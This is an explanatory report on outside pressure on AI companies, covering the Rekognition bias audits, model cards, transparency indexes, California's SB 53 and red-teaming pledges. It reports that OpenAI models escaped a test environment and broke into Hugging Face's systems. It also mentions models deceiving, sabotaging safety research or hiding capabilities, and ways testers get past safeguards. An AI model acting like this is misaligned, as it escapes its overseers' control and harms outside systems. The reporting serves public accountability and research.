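Amazon had also tested gender classification itself, on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. In another test, it compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test data for anyone to assess bias. The photo-matching result also doesn't show how many true matches the software missed at that threshold.

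Wood added that AWS could not reproduce the auditors' results, and Amazon later accused the ACLU and MIT of refusing to release their data and testing parameters. POGO calls that accusation false, because the MIT method had been public for about a year. Amazon had some grounds for complaint, since the auditors had kept the portraits private, but IBM had built a replica of the portrait set.

The open letter's signatories went beyond accuracy and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement because no laws or required standards were in place to prevent misuse. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition* put the initial number of signatories at about two dozen, and POGO later counted 73. They included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Gebru also signed, so the group was not wholly independent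 of the audits. Another signatory, Anima Anandkumar, had been a principal scientist at AWS.

In Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini advises the company to halt police and government surveillance uses at once and to submit its current models to NIST for testing. Amazon could have submitted the models and still sold the technology to police.

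### Investors and cities

In December 2018, a group of religious investors filed a resolution asking Amazon's board to ban sales of face recognition to government agencies unless independent evidence showed that the technology did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon’s response re shareholder resolution*, 2019). Amazon answered the Resource Centre's request for comment with links, including one to an AWS blog post. In January, a coalition also wrote to the company. The letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), quoted Amazon employees and criticised Bezos for suggesting that society would develop an "immune response" to such technologies.

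The board opposed the resolution, telling shareholders that new technology should not be banned "because of its potential misuse" (*Amazon shareholders support selling face recognition tech to police*). At the annual meeting on 22 May 2019, Shankar Narayan of the ACLU argued for the ban, saying that face surveillance would change the balance of power between government and individuals "even if perfectly accurate" (WTVR, *Amazon wins facial recognition vote*, 2019). The ban won 2.4% of the vote. A separate proposal to study Rekognition's effects on civil rights and privacy won 27.5% (Dastin, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*, 2019).

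On the day of the meeting, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of the technology. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) also addressed the distinction Amazon had relied on between analysis and recognition. She wanted any law to cover both, because software that only estimates skin type or gender can still help police profile people. She cited an Intercept investigation that found IBM had equipped New York police to search video by skin tone.

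Cities put pressure on the buyers by restricting facial recognition. San Francisco banned it in May 2019, and Raji and Buolamwini list Oakland and Somerville among other cities that restricted or banned it. Portland later extended its ban to private businesses. A city ban removes a potential customer without the vendor's agreement, but it applies only within that city.

None of this had ended Amazon's police sales by early 2020. Microsoft, which had asked for regulation, also opposed a complete halt. Its president, Brad Smith, said in early 2019 that a ban on all government use risked being "cruel in its humanitarian effect", and gave the search for missing children as an example.

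### Three announcements in four days

George Floyd, a Black man, died on 25 May 2020 after a white Minneapolis police officer pressed a knee into his neck for several minutes. Protests against police violence spread across the United States. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each made an announcement about facial recognition.

| Company | What it would stop | For how long | What the announcement left in place |
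|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Offering, developing and researching general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | No end date | Support for existing clients |
| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of Rekognition | One year | Use by organisations that help trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to US police departments | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" | Sales to customers other than the police |

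IBM gave up the most because it left the general market instead of only refusing one kind of customer. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the decision in a letter to Congress on racial justice. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) quotes Krishna's call for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology. IBM would still support clients who already had the technology, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

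In its two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules, and offered to help. It did not say whether "police" included federal agencies, and did not answer questions about this, Courthouse News reported. Campaigners had asked for an end to all government sales, so the pause was a partial concession at best. Some of them dismissed it as a "public relations stunt", Thorbecke reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (2020).

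Smith said in an interview that Microsoft had no police customers in the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). The pledge therefore restricted only future sales.

### How much the audits contributed

The protests largely explain when Amazon halted police use. It had defended that use for two years, through the ACLU test, the re-audit and the open letter, then halted it 16 days after Floyd's death. Amazon's statement did not mention Floyd or the protests, though IBM's letter had named him. Pisani's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (2020) notes that Amazon did not say why it was acting then.

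Amazon wrote that "in recent days" Congress seemed ready to regulate. Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal use of facial recognition and ban its use with body-worn cameras, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. Amazon may have paused police use because it expected a law. But the bill was itself a response to the protests, so this explanation is consistent with the protests having influenced Amazon's decision.

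The protests explain less well why the companies chose this product. Demonstrators were angry about police violence, and a company that wanted to respond could have made a donation or issued a statement of sympathy. But by June 2020, campaigners had spent two years asking for one specific thing, and the audits had given them a simple reason to connect face software with racial injustice. Pisani's report for the Associated Press introduced the technology as one that critics faulted for misidentifying people with darker skin. Another news report, *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year*, also mentioned the gender study. More directly, demonstrators worried that police would use the software to make unjust arrests at the protests.

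Campaigners stressed their own role. The ACLU (2020) said it had taken Amazon two years to reach this point, and the digital rights group Access Now credited years of pressure from civil society and investors. Microsoft told CRN, in *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*, that it had been working on principles for facial recognition for two years, which would mean the work began in 2018, the year Gender Shades was published.

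The campaign probably determined what the companies would give up, while the timing came from the protests. The effect of the audits is harder to isolate, because the demand to stop selling predated both tests of Rekognition and Amazon never conceded the point about accuracy. Amazon's moratorium came closest to the open letter's position that police sales should wait for legislation.

### After the first year

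Amazon's moratorium was due to expire in June 2021. Congress had still not passed a law when Amazon extended the pause indefinitely on 18 May. The ACLU (2021) called the threats from police use "identical" to those of the year before. Amazon can still end the pause when it likes, whereas Microsoft had at least named a condition for ending its own.

Investors also continued their campaign with a later shareholder proposal, posted on a site run by the investor network PRI. They complained that there was little evidence the board had rigorously assessed the risks to Amazon from privacy and human rights harms. They also objected to Rekognition's claimed ability to detect emotions such as fear, which a government could use against dissenters. Microsoft later dropped emotion detection from its general face service.

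The pledges by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did not bind the dozens of other developers whose algorithms NIST had tested. Microsoft's Brad Smith acknowledged in June 2020 that the pledges would achieve less if other companies did not join, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Clearview AI went on supplying police. The three larger companies had well-known brands to protect and many other products to sell, but Clearview depended on face matching and would have given up much of its business by making the same pledge. A police department that lost Rekognition in 2020 could therefore turn to another supplier, unless its city had banned the technology.

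## Model cards, system cards and transparency scores

Buolamwini and Gebru had asked companies to publish accuracy figures for each subgroup, but no standard document for such figures existed. Eight months after the audit, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, October 2018), which Gebru co-wrote, proposed one. It recommended that developers release every trained model with a model card, a one- or two-page record of what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Most leading labs now publish something similar, but many leave out information that outsiders have repeatedly asked for.

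### The 2018 proposal

Mitchell and colleagues were worried that systematic errors in commercial software were being found only after the software was in use. Researchers had found such errors in software for detecting faces, flagging abusive comments and informing decisions in criminal justice, and Gender Shades was one of the paper's main examples. People choosing a model had little information beforehand, because its documentation, if it had any, rarely covered likely failures or performance for different groups. As precedents from other industries, the paper cited the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply to show how each part performs under test, and the US Food and Drug Administration's 1998 requirement that drug developers break down trial results by age, race and gender.

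The proposed card has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance and any decision thresholds |
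| Evaluation data | The datasets used for testing, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same for training, where the developer can provide it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical questions that the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any remaining warnings and advice |

The quantitative analyses come closest to what Buolamwini and Gebru wanted. Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people can hide a failure on darker-skinned women, so developers are supposed to report results for combinations of groups too. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but overlooked that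 the secretaries were all white.

The proposal let developers keep commercial secrets. They did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and some could provide only minimal information about their training data. No one could enforce the proposal, but Mitchell and colleagues hoped that customers would compare cards when choosing a model, which would give developers a reason to write good ones.

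Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses, including Gebru, who had moved there from Microsoft. The ninth was Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, who ran the second Gender Shades test. Model cards are therefore a mixed case of inside and outside influence. The authors made a public recommendation to the whole industry at an academic conference, but those at Google could also argue for it in internal meetings. Google's use of model cards is therefore weak evidence that outsiders changed its practice. Adoption at other companies is better evidence, because the authors had no authority there.

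Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, adopted the format most directly, writing guidelines for model cards and building a tool that helps people fill them in. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, while OpenAI publishes longer system cards, which also cover matters the 2018 form did not mention, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models released between April 2025 and September 2026 by nine labs, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to the website, the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long.

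Even such a long document often omits information that the original two-page form included. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the cards and technical reports of many large developers lacked essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Six of the 13 companies assessed, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models. The original card, designed by Google researchers, had a place for basic details of the architecture in its first section.

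### What developers write and what they leave out

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and nobody checks its card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. These models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a typical user was far more likely to encounter a documented model than the 42.8% share suggests.

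Some developers had a card but had not filled it in. Liang and colleagues searched each card for keywords that signal a particular section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Keyword matching probably misses some limitations that developers described under other headings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between the shares of cards with training and limitations sections. Developers wrote mostly about how they had built the model, which is useful to other developers, and much less about where it might fail, the subject that had prompted the proposal. The gap was also widening, with the share of cards that had a training section rising by 0.2% a week while the shares with limitations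 and evaluation sections fell.

Where developers did report test results, they tended to give one overall score for a whole dataset, the kind of figure that had made the products in Gender Shades look reliable.

Environmental impact was the other section filled in more often, because software was filling it in automatically. Of the 639 cards with this section, 542 contained text that matched a template from one of two automated model-building tools, which insert an estimate of carbon emissions. Few developers had decided to report their emissions, because the toolmakers had made reporting the default. That may be an easier way to change a practice than persuading thousands of developers one by one.

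Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. In November 2022 a co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result. The estimated effect is the change for the models with new cards minus the change for the others. The Gender Shades retest lacked the data for this calculation.

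The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was about zero. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models as well. Good cards might attract some users, but an experiment on 42 models is too small to settle the question. Downloads are concentrated among models with cards, but this may be because the makers of popular models have more time to write documentation.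 If customers do not reward good cards, the 2018 proposal has no other way to press developers to write them.

### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on companies by ranking them. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it publishes enough information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. For example, a company can earn one point by disclosing its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another by disclosing its policy on suing outsiders who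 test its model in good faith.

Two researchers score every indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company then receives its draft scores and can contest them or supply more information before publication.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
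| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first results as unimpressive, with even the top scores ranging only from 47 to 54. For the second edition, the researchers asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators instead of relying on the information they could find themselves. Fourteen companies did so, publishing new information about an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

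This is some of the strongest evidence in the field that an outside request changed what companies publish. The companies disclosed the information in reports they wrote to answer the index's questions, and some set up internal procedures to produce those reports. A general trend towards openness would not explain why so much information came out in that form at that time.

All eight companies in both editions raised their scores, by 19 points on average, but AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained one. Some of the new information was less revealing than the count suggests. Several companies earned points on data labour by explaining that they had not used human labour to create their training data. Others, however, disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used, which outsiders would have struggled to work out.

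The researchers' questions still had an effect in 2025. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points from draft to final version. Wang and colleagues had found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that made security pledges to the White House had published nothing about how they protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies had published something about this, some of them because the researchers asked.

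### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score dropped by 17 points between the second and third editions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a decline in transparency, though it notes that the criteria had changed. The set of companies scored had also changed, which affected the average more.

By a rough calculation from the published scores, about three points of the fall come from the departure of five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024. Another eight or nine come from the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and the other two 14 each. The remaining points, about six, come from the nine companies in both editions.

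| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Even for these nine companies, only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and changed, merged or split old ones to make the other 36. They also made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

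Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted the year before to 30% for the 2025 edition, when only seven of 23 agreed to write a report. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six companies they considered too important to omit, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap probably exists because the researchers lacked information that only the companies could have supplied, though companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive. For the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average fell by only about two points.

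The overall average is thus poor evidence that the industry became more secretive, but some companies did stop disclosing specific information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025, and stopped disclosing the number of chips used for training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and when the company suspends users. Its card for o3, the model assessed in 2025, contained much less on the subject.

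Mistral's score fell 37 points partly because the company disclosed less and partly because the researchers assessed a different kind of product. In 2024 they assessed a model with downloadable weights, but by 2025 Mistral's main model was closed.

Companies gave commercial reasons for some of these omissions. For 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that it was withholding proprietary information to protect its competitive position. Google argued that details of computing power and architecture could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. Copyright lawsuits gave developers another reason to withhold information about training data, where scores have been low in every edition.

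IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so at least one large company can disclose them fully. Disclosure may also be good for IBM's business. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy enough for such customers. The prospect of a high score may have encouraged IBM to disclose more, but its customers would have given it a reason to do so anyway. Five of the largest US developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished close together in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

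No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When one does, it will be harder to credit the index with any improvement on training data, because the European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. The researchers have aligned their indicators with the official template and expect scores to rise as a result. They also report that the first edition helped to shape the act's transparency rules, and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped to write the code of practice that explains how to comply.

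### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

An annual ranking can do little when a company releases a model without documentation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised governments that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and risks, and disclose whether outside organisations had taken part in testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and promoted it as ahead of its competitors by "meaningful margins". Critics complained that Google had broken its Seoul promise and earlier ones, including its 2023 pledges to the White House.

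Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). On 28 April the company added information about testing by outsiders. In May it said a fuller technical report would follow when it made the final version of the model generally available, and a longer report came out in late June.

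Google based its defence on having labelled the March release a "preview". The label allowed Google to argue that the real release, and with it the deadline for full documentation, was still to come. But the public could already use the model, so the risks that a card is supposed to describe were present from the first day.

In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in late August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every government agency and outside organisation involved in testing, with dates. They also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

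A spokesperson answered that Google was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. The spokesperson supplied one fact the lawmakers had wanted, but gave no testing dates or timetable and did not accept their definition of deployment, so the reply was at most a partial concession.

The April card, the addition and the June report all came before the letter, so it cannot have caused them. The earlier criticism may have hastened the April documents, but the main evidence for that is how soon they followed it, and Google had reason to publish some kind of card anyway. The letter could have affected only later models. Free Systems includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, so Google has kept publishing cards. The collection gives only the month for each model, so it doesn't show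 whether the cards appeared on release day.

Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's and drew similar complaints. OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". As long as the promise is voluntary, the company that made it decides which models and dates it covers.

### California makes the promises binding

California changed this in part with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a set of rules for measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. These developers may not make misleading statements about whether they comply. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

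Companies already had frameworks of this kind. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. In Bovens's terms, publishing a framework voluntarily had not created accountability, because nobody could impose a sanction for ignoring it. SB 53 lets the state attorney general take a company to court if it ignores its framework.

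The companies still choose most of the content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law, explains the reasoning. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain powers to check. This approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws without setting rules that might soon be out of date. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

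The lenient terms also had a political origin. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

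The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

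Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex. There it said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

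Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not measure the ability definitively and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Even on the most favourable reading, it had decided what a binding rule meant in the same document in which it announced that its new model passed.

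The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public outcome appears to have followed by early December 2026.

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model would get a tier from one to three for each risk. There is no direct evidence that the February complaint influenced the framework.

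By September, the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of at least three violations that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing risk tiers for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

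This complaint is easier to check than the February one, because a reader can confirm that the tiers are missing. Astra's system card is 28,000 words long but has no section for any of the four categories. According to the Midas Project, the omission matters most for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet.

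Those models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, has called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

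## Red-teaming pledges and access for outside testers

System cards mostly report tests that the lab ran or commissioned itself, so readers have to trust the lab about the results. Critics have therefore asked labs to let outsiders do some of the testing, and since 2023 most large developers have promised this in some form. But they have mainly admitted testers they chose themselves, and have done much less to protect people who test their products uninvited.

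### How red-teaming moved into AI

In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its systems as a real adversary would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI community borrowed the term and widened it. An AI red team looks for anything a model should not do, such as writing hate speech, revealing personal details from its training data or explaining how to acquire a weapon, whereas a security team looks for ways into a network. Testers often only need to type requests into a chat window. Outsiders have found that safeguards can fail in languages with little training text, that models can give way to persuasion, and that customers can remove safeguards by retraining a model through the company's API.

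The term "red-teaming" also no longer implies permission. In AI, it can mean testing by experts whom a lab invites before release, or by strangers who probe a public product without asking. Invited testers can catch a fault before it harms anyone, but the lab chooses who they are. Uninvited testers choose their own questions and publish what they like, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but they may break the company's terms of service.

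Computer security already had rules for uninvited testers. Many software companies pay "bug bounties" for reported flaws and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what hackers may test and how long they must keep a finding confidential, usually 90 days. Some add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who follow the rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. AI labs began using the term red-teaming well before they extended these protections to people who test models for safety.

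### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments:

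- red-team models, both internally and with independent experts
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose
- research the risks to society
- use AI to tackle major social problems

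The red-teaming commitment was fairly specific about what to test but did not define how much testing was enough. Companies were to check whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or find and exploit software flaws, whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The commitment applied only to future models more powerful than any already released, GPT-4 included, so a company could launch a new model that didn't exceed that level without red-teaming it. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking that they kept them.

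At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had also signed the White House pledges, and the other seven included Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The Seoul commitments cover risk management, accountability and transparency, and centre on a promise to publish a safety framework. They are weaker on outside testing than the White House pledges, because a company could arguably keep its disclosure promise by saying it used no outside testers. Critics of Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro accused the company of breaking even this disclosure promise.

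Governments applied most of the direct pressure behind both sets of pledges. When the Biden administration announced the first, it said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities and "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". An executive order on AI followed in October 2023. A company that expected rules anyway could easily show good faith by making a flexible promise without penalties. The Seoul commitments came out of a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, where 29 governments signed a declaration calling for more transparency from developers. Critics such as the signatories of the March 2023 pause letter added to the alarm that governments were responding to, but it is hard to trace any particular commitment to them.

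### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Three concern red-teaming: whether the company tests internally, uses outside experts, and covers all the named risks in its tests. The researchers went through each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

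A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it met. OpenAI came top with 25, or 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four, or 13.3%. The average depends on the version of the study. The published paper gives 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract, while Wang and colleagues' abstract on the journal's website has 52%. The table below uses the published results for the overall scores. The red-teaming figures and the companies' scores on single commitments come from the longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

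| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Rewarding reports of flaws | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 76.7% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% | 35% | 34% | 17% |

The 17% figure for protecting model weights comes from the paper's abstract, but the results section has 22.9%. Scoring Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0% in one calculation and 100% in the other would explain the whole difference. The paper's text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, which fits the lower figure.

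Only half of the 16 companies had published evidence of red-teaming by outsiders, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the named risks. Six scored zero on red-teaming. Eight scored zero on rewarding reports of flaws, which Wang and colleagues found especially surprising because a company that offers a bounty has every reason to advertise it. These companies are unlikely to have been offering bounties privately, since outsiders need to know about a bounty to respond to it.

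A low score on some other commitments is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves, or share information with a government that it has no right to make public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its word. It got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, though the programme may well have covered them.

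The scores can also overstate companies' performance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the average would fall to about 47%. The researchers also assessed only one flagship model per company, although the pledge to use outside red-teamers covered every major release within its scope.

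Even a deserved point does not show that the pledge changed anything. The researchers searched for actions going back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, and had no earlier scores for comparison. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so it could meet the outside-testing indicator by continuing what it already did.

The scores may also reflect what companies were doing before they signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six companies in the table were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74.4%,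 compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

### Terms of service that forbid testing

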